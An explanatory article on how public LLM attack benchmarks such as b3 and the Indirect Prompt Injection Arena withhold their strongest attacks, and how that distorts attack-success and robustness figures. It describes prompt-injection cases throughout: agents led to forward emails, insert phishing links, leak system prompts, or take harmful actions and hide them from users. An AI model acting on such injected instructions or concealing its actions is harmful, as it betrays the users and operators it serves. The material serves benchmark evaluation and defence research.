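# How withholding the strongest attacks distorts robustness estimates from public adversarial benchmarks

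## What a public attack benchmark measures

Adversarial benchmarks for large language models are collections of attacks that researchers run against a model to measure how often it misbehaves. Developers report the scores when they release a model, and companies can use them to decide which model to build on. Some benchmark makers keep their most effective attacks private, partly to avoid arming real attackers and partly to stop developers from tuning a model to the test. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) did this with the b3 benchmark in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, released 95 successful attacks, none of which had worked on a closed-source model.

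The full pool is all the attacks that a benchmark's makers collected. The public set is the part they release, and the withheld set is the part they hold back because those attacks are the most effective. An outsider who tests a model on the public set gets a percentage that is easy to overinterpret.

### Attacks, replays and judges

In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions that compete with those of the application or its user. The injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if the attacker plants it in a web page, document or email that the model will read later. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. An agent (a model that can act through software tools) reads the instruction while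 summarising an inbox and, if the attack works, forwards the messages.

A benchmark stores each attack with its context: the application's standing instructions, any documents or tools in play, and the attacker's goal. The tester inserts the attack into this context, runs the model and scores the output. Bazinska and colleagues repeat this five times per attack, score each output from 0 to 1, and average over repetitions, attacks and contexts. The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks and attempts it includes.

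A stored list of this kind is a static test set, meaning it does not change in response to the model or defence under test. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response, for instance by rewording it after a refusal or by studying how a particular filter works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a convincing test of a defence needs adaptive attackers, since blocking a known list is comparatively easy.

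A benchmark also needs a way to decide what counts as success. If the goal is a concrete action, such as sending a file, a short program can check for it. Free text needs a judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a second LLM with written criteria. The choice of judge can affect the score more than anything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. Attacks that translate the request into a little-used language had an ASR of 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% under a classifier and 2.7% under an LLM judge. The researchers read the final answers from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

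Judges have less obvious faults too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that an attack can fool the judge along with the model, and that a defence which uses the judge as its own output filter will get a perfect score by construction. Even honest errors add up in a predictable way. If α is the true success rate, then, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show, the measured ASR will on average be

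TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The second term matters most when attacks are weak. Take a true rate of 2% and a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. The measured ASR is then about 3.8%, and more than half of the recorded successes are false.

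### Why an attack works only some of the time

An LLM usually picks each next piece of text at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and compliance the next. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely choice. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B with no jailbreak applied. With one answer per request, their LLM judge classified none as successful. With 100 answers per request at the same temperature, it identified at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal manual review put the figure at about 42%.

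Some of the variation comes from the judge. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked LLM judges for ten verdicts on each attack and counted an attack as successful only if all ten marked it as harmful. The ASR was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The drop vanished when they set the judge's own temperature to zero, so the judge caused the inconsistency in that experiment.

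An attack's strength is thus a probability. The elicitation probability of attack *a*, written p(a), is the chance that this one fixed prompt produces the unwanted behaviour in a single sampled output. It depends on the model and its settings, and a benchmark can only estimate it from a handful of runs. Five failures in five runs are weak evidence that an attack is harmless, because they are compatible with a p(a) as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

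### Four quantities that share a name

Papers and press releases use "attack success rate" or "robustness" for at least four different things.

The mean ASR over a set is the average of p(a) across its attacks, or the probability that an attack picked at random from the set succeeds on a single try. Because every attack has equal weight, the mean can be low even when a few attacks nearly always work, if the set also contains thousands of weak ones.

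The success rate of the best attack is the largest p(a) in the set. An attacker who can identify that attack has no reason to use any other. Estimating this rate takes more care than estimating a mean, because the highest score in a long list is partly due to luck. The tester has to rerun the top-scoring attacks to see which ones still score high.

The chance of at least one success in k attempts depends on persistence as well as strength. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, it equals

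1 − (1 − p)^k.

With different attacks, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of their separate failure probabilities. This probability rises quickly with the number of attempts, and some published comparisons have been misleading because they confused it with a single-attempt rate. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one in which a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and an older method, GCG, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 sampled responses per request and needed only one to succeed, whereas GCG had a single response. Over 392 attempts, even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition also increases the chance of a judging error. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such answers.

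The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. It holds for fresh samples from an unchanged model in an unchanged situation, but p usually differs between situations, and using the average p then overestimates the attacker's chance of success. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives an example. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, against a deployment in which an older fallback model answered most of the requests. Of all attempts, 9.26% succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, a scenario would have survived all 200 with a probability of about four in a billion, but nine scenarios did. The average also doesn't show that the attacker succeeded at least once in the other 31, more than three quarters of the scenarios. Zou reported a similar gap in *Current State of AI Agent Security*,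 a talk about a public attack competition. Roughly one chat in 25 produced a policy violation, yet the participants broke every agent.

Worst-case robustness is how well a model withstands the most effective attack that an attacker with a stated budget and knowledge could construct, whether or not anyone has written that attack down yet. The budget covers attempts, computing power and skilled labour. Knowledge can range from full access to the model's internals to seeing only its answers. Nasr and colleagues treat worst-case robustness as what matters for a defence, and they do not artificially limit the attacker's computing power.

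No list can tell an evaluator which attack on an LLM is the strongest. Rando and colleagues contrast LLMs with earlier work on image classifiers, where researchers often limited the attacker to tiny pixel changes and could search automatically for the worst case. Any text may be an attack on an LLM, and automated search works poorly over that space. In 2025, Rando and colleagues reported that people working by hand still found stronger attacks than algorithms did.

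One confirmed success proves that the model has a weakness, however many other attacks fail. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming (deliberate attack by friendly testers) is meant only to provide such an "existence proof", not to measure a success rate. A failed attack is evidence only about that attack, and weak evidence if the tester ran it only a few times. Applying the result to other attacks requires a further argument that they resemble the one that failed. The best attack in any set therefore gives only a lower bound on what the strongest attacker can achieve.

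### A pool of 10,000 attacks

A hypothetical example shows how much the four quantities can differ. Suppose a benchmark's makers have collected 10,000 attacks. Against a certain model, ten succeed 60% of the time and the other 9,990 succeed 2% of the time. The makers withhold those ten and publish the rest.

| Quantity | Full pool | Public set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR | 2.06% | 2.00% |
| Success rate of the best attack | 60% | 2% |
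| At least one success in ten attempts, attacks drawn at random | 19% | 18% |
| At least one success in ten attempts, ten strongest attacks | 99.99% | 18% |
| Success rate of the best attack anyone could construct | at least 60% | at least 2% |

Removing the ten strong attacks barely changes the mean success rate, because they were only a thousandth of the pool. A developer who computed the mean before and after the removal would probably attribute the difference to noise. But the highest success rate of any single attack falls by 58 percentage points, from 60% to 2%. An attacker who tries each of the ten strongest attacks once fails every time with probability 0.4^10, about one in ten thousand. With ten public attacks, that probability is 0.98^10, or 82%, and the attacker would need about 454 attempts at 2% each to be as likely to succeed at least once as with the ten withheld attacks.

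The two rows for ten attempts also differ in the full pool, only because one attacker knows which attacks are good and the other doesn't. That knowledge makes a difference of 81 percentage points in the full pool and none in the public set, where all attacks are equally weak.

The example simplifies in two ways. It treats the 60% as an independent chance of success on each attempt. If all ten attacks instead always worked in the same six situations out of ten and never in the other four, ten attempts would do no better than one, and the 99.99% would fall to 60%. It also assumes the benchmark's makers know exactly which ten attacks to remove. If they had only five runs per attack to go by, about 38 of the 2% attacks would succeed at least twice by luck and show a rate of 40% or more, while roughly one in eleven of the strong attacks would succeed once or not at all. A single round of testing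 would therefore put some weak attacks in the withheld set and could leave a strong attack in the public one.

Withholding the strong attacks barely changed the mean here because they were so rare. If the pool had contained 1,000 of them instead of ten, withholding them would have cut the mean from 7.8% to 2%. An outsider with only the public set sees 2% in either case, and needs to know which of the four quantities, if any, can still be estimated accurately from that set.

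## Two benchmarks that published only their weaker attacks

The hypothetical benchmark left out the ten strongest of its 10,000 attacks, and the true strength of every attack was known. A real benchmark has to define strength, estimate it from a limited number of runs and set a cutoff. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and b3 did this differently, so a low score on one public set doesn't mean the same thing as a low score on the other.

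### How b3's makers chose their attacks

Lakera, an AI security company, built the b3 benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The attacks come from an online game, Gandalf: Agent Breaker, in which players try to subvert ten simulated applications. In one, the player hides text in a web page so that an AI travel planner will add a phishing link to an itinerary. In another, the player tries to make an AI cycling coach reveal its confidential instructions. Bazinska and colleagues test only the step at which the model reads the attack, which they call a threat snapshot, so they don't have to simulate the rest of the agent.

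For b3, 947 recruits played a trial version of the game, which assigned each player at random to one of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. After every attack, the player saw the application's response and a score from 0 to 100. A score above 75 unlocked the next difficulty level. The players produced 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75.

The same seven models then served as the reference models. The researchers reran every successful attack on all seven and averaged its scores over models and repetitions. For each of the 30 combinations of application and defence level, they picked the seven attacks with the highest averages, going further down the list when they had already picked an attack at another level. The first of the three defence levels uses a basic system prompt (the application's standing instructions), and the second uses a stricter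 one. The third uses the basic prompt but also has the model review its own response and veto it if necessary.

This left 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the collection, and the paper's ranking of 34 models is based on them. Each application has 21 of these attacks, which the researchers ran five times at each of the three levels. Scoring one model therefore takes 3,150 responses.

Averaging over seven models favors attacks that transfer, meaning that they were found against one model but also work on others. An attack that always broke one reference model and never broke the others would average one seventh, or about 0.14. It would have had little chance of being among the 210, even though anyone targeting that one model would want it most. The 210 are the attacks that worked best on average, and some of the attacks left out may be more effective against a particular model.

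Bazinska and colleagues removed "the most effective attacks" from the public data, but they don't give the cutoff or the number removed. Their appendix describes a likely rule. To check whether the ranking depends on the choice of attacks, they built a "low quality" variant of the benchmark by dropping every attack that scored above 0.75 on at least one of the seven models, then making their usual selection from the rest. They also call the public release "the lower quality attack dataset". Lakera lists it on Hugging Face under a name ending in "weak", with 630 rows, which is what 210 attacks at three defence levels would produce. The wording and the size fit the rule in the appendix, but they don't prove that Lakera used it.

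If it did, the public set consists of attacks that had already failed one attempt at replication. Every candidate had scored above 75 out of 100 in the game against the model its author was playing. To stay in the data, it then had to score 0.75 or less on all seven models, including that one. Some of these attacks probably first succeeded by luck, and others may have stopped working because the researchers adjusted the applications during the trial.

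Whether a benchmark withholds attacks by their average or maximum score also affects what stays public. Suppose an attack scores 1.0 on one of the seven reference models and 0 on the other six. A rule that removes the attacks with the highest averages would leave it in the public set, where anyone testing that one model would find a serious weakness. A rule that removes any attack scoring above 0.75 on any reference model would withhold it. This second rule caps the measured score of every public attack at 0.75 on the reference models, however vulnerable they are, but not on other models.

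### Why 0.56 and 0.18 are not like for like

Attacks in the open data have a mean score of 0.18 across models and defence levels, while the best 210 attacks average 0.56. Bazinska and colleagues call the difference "stark" and take it as a sign of how much a benchmark needs strong attacks. The two averages don't justify tripling a model's score on the public set to estimate its score on the strong attacks.

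Most of b3's scoring rules give partial credit, so its average scores are not success rates. The cycling coach's score, for example, depends on how much of its confidential prompt appears in the output. An average of 0.56 could mean a complete leak in 56% of runs or a leak of a little over half the prompt in every run, and the difference may matter a great deal to a company.

Selection also affects both averages, because the researchers chose the 210 attacks for their high measured scores, which are partly luck. For example, suppose one application and level has 300 candidate attacks, roughly the average in b3, and each succeeds in exactly 30% of runs. If the researchers run each attack once on each of seven models and keep the seven attacks with the highest scores, those seven will show an average success rate of about 73%. With five runs per model, the average will still be about 49%. Fresh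 runs of the chosen attacks would bring it back to 30%.

Real attacks do differ in strength, so only part of b3's gap can come from luck. It is hard to tell how large that part is, because Bazinska and colleagues reran the 210 attacks to produce the ranking but don't specify whether the 0.56 comes from those reruns or from the runs used to select the attacks. They also list fresh scores on the 210 attacks for 19 models with reasoning enabled, a setting in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Those scores range from 0.20 to 0.59 and average 0.38, with only one above 0.56. The drop could have causes other than luck, since reasoning generally lowered the scores and most of the 19 models were not reference models. But 0.56 clearly overstates the effect of the best 210 attacks on a typical model on that list.

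Removing the strongest attacks lowered the public average by design. Sorting any pool of attacks by strength and splitting it would produce some gap between the two sets. The size of that gap, here 0.38, and the ratio between the averages depend on where the researchers made the cut as well as on how strong the strongest attacks are. Neither average describes the full pool of 194,331 attacks, most of which failed in the game.

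### Which attacks the public tool runs

Anyone can run b3 through Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests. Its maintainers, in the documentation page *b3*, direct users who want "the exact same results" as the paper to a ready-made script. Bazinska (2026), in *How to Run the Backbone Breaker Benchmark (B3)* on Lakera's site, recommends the same script under the heading "Reproducing the Paper's Results" and warns that running all the models costs thousands of dollars in fees. A reader of either guide would not learn that the public attacks are the weaker ones.

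The tool almost certainly runs on those weaker attacks. Its change log refers to functions that connect to Hugging Face, where Lakera lists only one b3 dataset, the weak one. It would also make no sense for Bazinska and colleagues to withhold their strongest attacks and then distribute them with a free tool. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of available tests, lists 630 samples for b3, matching the number of rows in Lakera's public dataset, but this proves little by itself because the 210 private attacks would also make 630 samples at three levels each. Users can point the tool to a different data file, so somebody with access to the private attacks could reproduce the ranking with the same code. Everyone else will get lower scores than the paper reports for the same models, without an obvious reason.

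As a result, a developer can easily overestimate its model's security. If 0.18 is the average across models on the public attacks, an average model will score about 0.18 on them. Lower scores indicate better security, and the best of the 19 reasoning models on the private attacks, Grok 4, scored 0.20. A company that tested its own model with the public tool and looked up the published scores might announce that it had beaten Grok 4, when its model had only faced weaker attacks. To compare the two fairly, it would have to run Grok 4 on the public attacks as well.

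Press coverage added some confusion about the size of the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source “b3” Benchmark to Boost LLM Security for Agents* described a high-quality dataset of 19,433 attacks. This is probably a misprint for 194,331, the number of attacks the players produced. That is about a thousand times the number used for the ranking.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second benchmark began as a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Anthropic proposed the competition, and Gray Swan, another AI security company, ran it with sponsorship from UK AISI and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a graphical interface. In each scenario, the participant controlled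 a single piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page.

Dziemian and colleagues set a stricter standard for success than most benchmarks do. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and an LLM judge scored the reply. If the agent forwarded the confidential file and then mentioned it to the user, the attack would normally have counted as a failure. The published success rates are therefore too low for someone who cares only about whether the file was leaked.

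In other respects the rules favoured the attacker. Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That bound can hold only for attackers no more skilled or persistent than the participants. A better-resourced attacker could do more damage under the same rules, so worst-case robustness may be lower than these results suggest.

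An attempt in the Arena is one chat with an agent. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. After the researchers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The ASR was thus 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report the rate per attempt, which counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure.

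They built a private benchmark by drawing up to nine of the successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. The cap kept attacks on the most vulnerable models from making up nearly all of the benchmark, but the counts were still uneven because so few attacks had succeeded against the most robust models. The benchmark included 344 attacks drawn from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from successes against Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then ran every attack once against all 13 models and two others.

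Only 95 attacks became public. All of them had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight Alibaba model that anyone can download and run, and none had transferred to a closed-source model. The private benchmark included 276 attacks from Qwen, so the public set contains about a third of those and none from the other 12 models.

This filter rule is quite different from b3's. It did not depend on how strong an attack was against Qwen. All 95 attacks had beaten Qwen at least once, and when the researchers reran the attacks that had broken Qwen, roughly half or more worked again. The public set is therefore a reasonably demanding test for Qwen, but it contains only attacks that the researchers already knew had failed against the nine closed models in the competition. A new open-weight model will score somewhere between Qwen and the closed models, depending on how closely its weaknesses resemble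 Qwen's.

A closed model should score near zero on the public set by construction, but not necessarily exactly zero. The researchers ran each attack once per model, and an attack that works 30% of the time will fail a single run 70% of the time. Some attacks must have passed the filter by such luck, and they could succeed if tried again. Choosing attacks for their failures therefore makes them look weaker than they are, the reverse of the selection effect in b3, where attacks chosen for their high scores look stronger than they are.

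### Four figures for Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the competition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate. The Arena yields at least four figures for each model.

| What the figure counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on the 95 public attacks | near 0%, by construction | near 0%, by construction |
| Successes on the 2,679 private attacks, one run each | 2.5% | 45% |
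| Successes per attempt in the competition | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

The scenario counts are out of 37 because Dziemian and colleagues excluded four pilot scenarios from their main results. The two models differ by a factor of about 17 or 18 in the competition and on the private benchmark, but on the public set the filter gives both roughly the same expected score. Retesting would probably separate them somewhat, since more of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro survived probably failed by chance. Even so, a tester who didn't know about the filter might well call both models secure.

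Opus 4.5 would still have scored about zero if Gray Swan had skipped the last step of the filter and published all 276 attacks that had broken Qwen. When the researchers reran those attacks on Opus 4.5, the success rate was 0% to the nearest percentage point. Even 276 failures out of 276 would be compatible with an average success rate of about 1% at the 95% confidence level. Participants actually broke Opus 4.5 at about half that rate, and they did so in a third of the scenarios.

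The 2.5% on the private benchmark corresponds to about 67 successes. Some of those were reruns of the 44 attacks that participants had originally found against Opus 4.5. According to Dziemian and colleagues, attacks on the Claude models worked again in at least half of the reruns, which would account for 22 or more of the 67. Without those 44 attacks, the rate would be about 1.7% or lower. The rate also depends heavily on which models the attacks were first found against. Most of the private attacks were found against models that are much easier to break, so a benchmark with more attacks found against robust models would have produced a higher rate for Opus 4.5.

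The 0.5%, by contrast, is the success rate across about 12,000 attempts, including first drafts and ideas that participants quickly gave up. It gives most weight to the scenarios that attracted the most effort. Participants made an average of about 324 attempts against Opus 4.5 in each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios. They broke 13, which suggests that the successes clustered in situations where the model was weak. Someone who deploys the model in one of those situations faces a much higher risk than 0.5% per attempt.

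The share of scenarios broken is the closest of the four figures to what a persistent attacker would want to know, but it can only grow as people try harder. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Participants might have broken more scenarios with another three weeks, so 13 of 37 is only what 464 people managed in the time they had.

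### Attacks on the strongest model work almost everywhere

Dziemian and colleagues ran every private attack on every model, so they could compare how well attacks transfer in each direction. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 12% to 69% of the time on other models, and were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5. Attacks on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%. Attacks on Qwen succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but rarely on the most robust ones (1% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5).

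Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks. A plainer explanation would produce a similar pattern. If attacks differ mainly in strength and models mainly in resistance, an attack strong enough to break the most resistant model should break most of the others too, while one that only just breaks a weak model should fail against more resistant ones. We can't easily tell from the data which explanation is right. The transfer rates for the Opus attacks fall well short of 100%, but many of the same attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on Opus 4.5, so much of the shortfall may be random.

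With only 44 attacks, a transfer rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The attacks are also not independent. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and people could reuse an approach that had worked on one model by adapting it for the next, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate transfer. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation as a simulation, and together these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If a filter removes such a family of attacks, the public set loses a whole method, so the number of missing attacks is a poor measure of the information lost.

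Still, the contrast between 44–81% and 0% is too large for these problems to explain. The attacks that broke Qwen are relatively safe to publish because they fail against Opus 4.5, so testers can't use them to learn how that model might fail. The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 would be far more informative, but publishing them would give attackers something that works about half the time or better against nearly every other model in the test.

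### Why the makers held attacks back

Bazinska and colleagues give two reasons for removing the strongest attacks from b3's public data. In their ethics statement, they say they did so "to further mitigate any misuse". Elsewhere they add that it makes it harder for model providers to overfit to the benchmark by training a model to resist its attacks without making the model more secure in general. They don't consider the risk of misuse very high, because the attacks are tailored to b3's own applications and became much less effective when the researchers used an LLM to adapt them to new ones.

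Another reason to withhold the strongest attacks was to give providers time to patch. Before the release, Bazinska and colleagues contacted all the affected providers and offered them the chance to fix their models. Lakera said in its launch announcement, *The Backbone Breaker Benchmark*, that it would publish the code once this process was complete. If patching were the only concern, Lakera could release the strongest attacks after a few months, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. But misuse and overfitting are reasons to keep them private for as long as the benchmark is in use.

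Dziemian and colleagues are less explicit about why they withheld attacks. They describe the most widely effective attack templates only in outline "to prevent misuse", and presumably withheld the attacks themselves for the same reason. They also warn that fixed benchmarks soon become obsolete and plan to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. Researchers who want results on the full private benchmark can ask Gray Swan to run it.

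Overfitting can't have been Dziemian and colleagues' main worry, because they gave many of the attacks to the developers. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models, while UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received all of them. By this rule, Anthropic would have received 337 attacks that had broken Claude models and another 957 that had broken open-weight models, together 48% of the private benchmark. The data was shared to support robustness research, and training on it may well make models safer. But a later Claude model's score on those attacks would partly reflect how well Anthropic had used them, and an improvement might not extend to attacks Anthropic had never seen.

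The two teams also differ in how much they disclose about the attacks they withheld. Readers can work out that Gray Swan's private benchmark contains 2,584 attacks beyond the 95 public ones, and can look up how many came from each model and how often the whole collection succeeded against each model. For b3, readers can find the average score of the best 210 attacks, but not the cutoff or the number of attacks above it.

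## What truncated and censored attack data can identify

In statistics, data are censored if it is known how many values lie beyond a cutoff but not what they are, as in the Arena benchmark, and truncated if even their number is unknown, as in the b3 benchmark.

Both problems are much older than AI. *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (2019) traces the study of truncated samples back to at least Francis Galton, who analysed the speeds of American trotting horses. *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens, 2018) discusses diamond mines, where the recovery process may miss large stones of 30 to 60 carats, which end up on waste dumps. A mine's owner wants to estimate, from the recovered stones alone, whether the dumps hold enough large ones to justify searching them again. Someone with only a benchmark's public set is in much the same position,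 except that the benchmark's makers removed the strongest attacks on purpose.

### Two likelihoods

Let F(s) be the probability that an attack drawn at random from the full pool has strength at most s, and let f(s) be the corresponding density. The benchmark's makers publish an attack if its strength is at most a cutoff t and withhold it otherwise. We assume for now that they measure strength without error, and on the same model that an outsider will later test.

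The likelihood of a candidate distribution is the probability (or density) that it assigns to the data we actually have. The usual estimate is the candidate with the highest likelihood. Under truncation, each published attack of strength x contributes

f(x) / F(t).

We divide by F(t) because an attack can appear in the data only if its strength is below the cutoff. Under censoring, with n published attacks and r withheld ones, the likelihood is (up to a constant)

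f(x₁) × f(x₂) × … × f(xₙ) × (1 − F(t))^r.

In the censored likelihood, each withheld attack contributes only the probability of exceeding the cutoff t, since we know nothing else about it. This likelihood equals the truncated likelihood multiplied by F(t)^n × (1 − F(t))^r, the probability of that particular split between n published and r withheld attacks. The number of withheld attacks therefore adds information about the share of the pool above the cutoff, but not about how far above it those attacks lie.

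### An example with 1,000 attacks

A success rate p can't exceed 1, which makes it awkward to use in simple formulas, so −ln(1 − p) is a more convenient measure of an attack's strength. On this scale, an attack that succeeds 63% of the time has a strength of 1, and one that succeeds 86% of the time has a strength of 2. The strengths of independent attempts add, so if they sum to 3, the probability that every attempt fails is e^−3, or about 5%.

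Suppose the strengths in a full pool of 1,000 attacks follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that f(s) = e^−s. (This is equivalent to success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%.) If the benchmark's makers withhold every attack with a strength above 1, they will publish about 632 attacks with an average strength of 0.42, which is less than half the true mean.

An outsider who knows the cutoff can correct for it. If the strengths are exponential with an unknown mean θ, the expected average of the published ones is

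θ − 1 / (e^(1/θ) − 1).

At θ = 1 this equals 0.42, so the method gives the right answer on average. But the estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the public average, which hardly moves as θ grows. A public average of 0.44 would imply a θ of about 1.4, 0.46 would imply about 2.1, and 0.5 would imply an infinite θ. With 632 published attacks, the 95% confidence interval for θ runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.4.

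If the makers also reveal that they withheld 368 attacks, the best estimate is

(sum of the published strengths + 368 × 1) / 632 = (264 + 368) / 632 = 1.0.

The interval narrows to about 0.93 to 1.09. An outsider who didn't know the number would need more than twelve times as many published attacks (over 7,000 more) to reach the same precision.

This result depends heavily on the exponential assumption. The formula counts each withheld attack as if its strength were exactly 1, which looks too low, but dividing by 632 instead of 1,000 compensates. This is equivalent to assuming that the withheld attacks exceed the cutoff by θ on average, as they would at any cutoff if strengths were exponentially distributed. The 368 withheld attacks would then have an average strength of 2, but no outsider has seen any of them. The published attacks and the number withheld would be the same if all 368 were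 just above the cutoff, or if they had an average strength of 6. The mean of the full pool would be 0.63 in the first case and about 2.5 in the second.

An outsider can check part of the assumed distribution by comparing it with a plot of the published attack strengths. A poor fit below the cutoff would refute the assumption. Even if the fit is good, the assumption could still be wrong above the cutoff, because another distribution might have the same shape up to that point and a different one beyond it.

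### When the cutoff is unknown too

The corrections above also require the outsider to know the filter rule. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (2018) proves that if the set of surviving values is unknown and can take any form, nobody can estimate even a normal distribution to arbitrary accuracy, however large the sample. The proof takes two different normal distributions and filters each so that the surviving values have the same distribution. That shared distribution has a density proportional, at every point, to the lower of the two original bell curves.

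A simple filter is less of an obstacle. According to *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, Shah and Jaiswal showed in 1966 how to estimate a normal distribution when the surviving values form an unknown interval. Values below a cutoff form an interval, so an outsider may not need to know the cutoff itself. But the outsider does need to know that the makers used a single cutoff on a single measure of strength, and has to assume a normal distribution.

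Sometimes an outsider can't even tell that anything is missing. Beirlant and colleagues developed a test for a tail that ends too abruptly and a way to estimate the odds that a value exceeds the cutoff, which are 368 to 632, or 0.58, in the exponential example. They write that if the cutoff lies far out in the tail, distinguishing such "light truncation" from no truncation is practically impossible. The hypothetical makers who withheld ten attacks out of 10,000 would leave no visible trace in the remaining 9,990.

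### Why more public data won't reveal the strongest attack

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it uniquely. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) distinguishes identification problems from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. Missing data cause an identification problem because a larger sample collected in the same way would have the same share missing.

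The public attacks in a filtered pool do not identify the success rate of the pool's strongest attack. In the earlier pool of 10,000 attacks, the ten withheld attacks succeed 60% of the time. A second pool could have the same 9,990 public attacks but ten withheld attacks that succeed 99% of the time, and in a third the withheld attacks could succeed only 5% of the time. An outsider would receive the same public set from all three. Any method that uses only this set must give the same answer each time, so it will be wrong for at least two of the pools, no matter how many times it runs each public attack.

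*A Statistical Taylor Theorem and Extrapolation of Truncated Densities* (Daskalakis, Kontonis and colleagues, 2021) gives a short version of the same argument. The curves e^−x and e^|x| are identical when x is negative, but when x is positive, the first falls and the second rises. Someone who sees only the negative side can't tell which curve it is.

They also prove that extrapolation is possible if the distribution is smooth enough. In their one-dimensional theorem, the values lie between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of the density has derivatives of every order, with the r-th derivative never larger than M^r for some constant M. The shape of such a density on any small interval determines it everywhere, much as a Taylor series at one point can determine a whole function. Given enough samples from below a cutoff, their method can approximate the entire distribution, including the part above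 the cutoff.

There is little reason to expect a collection of attacks to satisfy that smoothness condition. A new trick, like the simulation framing behind 63 of the Arena's attacks, can add a cluster of strong attacks without changing the distribution of the weaker ones, which the condition rules out. Success rates from five runs per attack can take only six values, so they don't form a smooth curve either. Extreme-value theory makes a weaker assumption, about only the shape of the upper tail, but it also runs into difficulties when the top of the sample is missing.

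### Bounds that need no assumption about shape

Even without a model of the strengths, a public set rules out some values. Let w be the share of the full pool that the makers withheld, A the mean success rate of the public set, and B the unknown mean success rate of the withheld set. The mean of the full pool is (1 − w)A + wB. Since B must lie between 0 and 1, the mean of the full pool must lie between

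(1 − w)A and (1 − w)A + w.

This is the basic step in the approach that Manski and others call partial identification. Molinari (2020) proves in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that these worst-case bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. The proof assigns every missing item the lowest possible value for one end of the interval and the highest for the other. The interval has width w, and testing the public attacks more thoroughly does not narrow it.

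The success rate of the best attack has much weaker bounds. It is at least the highest rate in the public set, and it could be as high as 1 if the makers withheld even one attack.

| Pool | Share withheld | Public mean | Full-pool mean | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10,000 withheld | 0.1% | 2% | 2.0% to 2.1% | 2% to 100% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 withheld | 10% | 2% | 1.8% to 11.8% | 2% to 100% |
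| Exponential example | 36.8% | 31.6% | 20% to 57% | 63% to 100% |
| The Arena's benchmark, for a model with no success on the public set | 96.5% | 0% | 0% to 96.5% | 0% to 100% |

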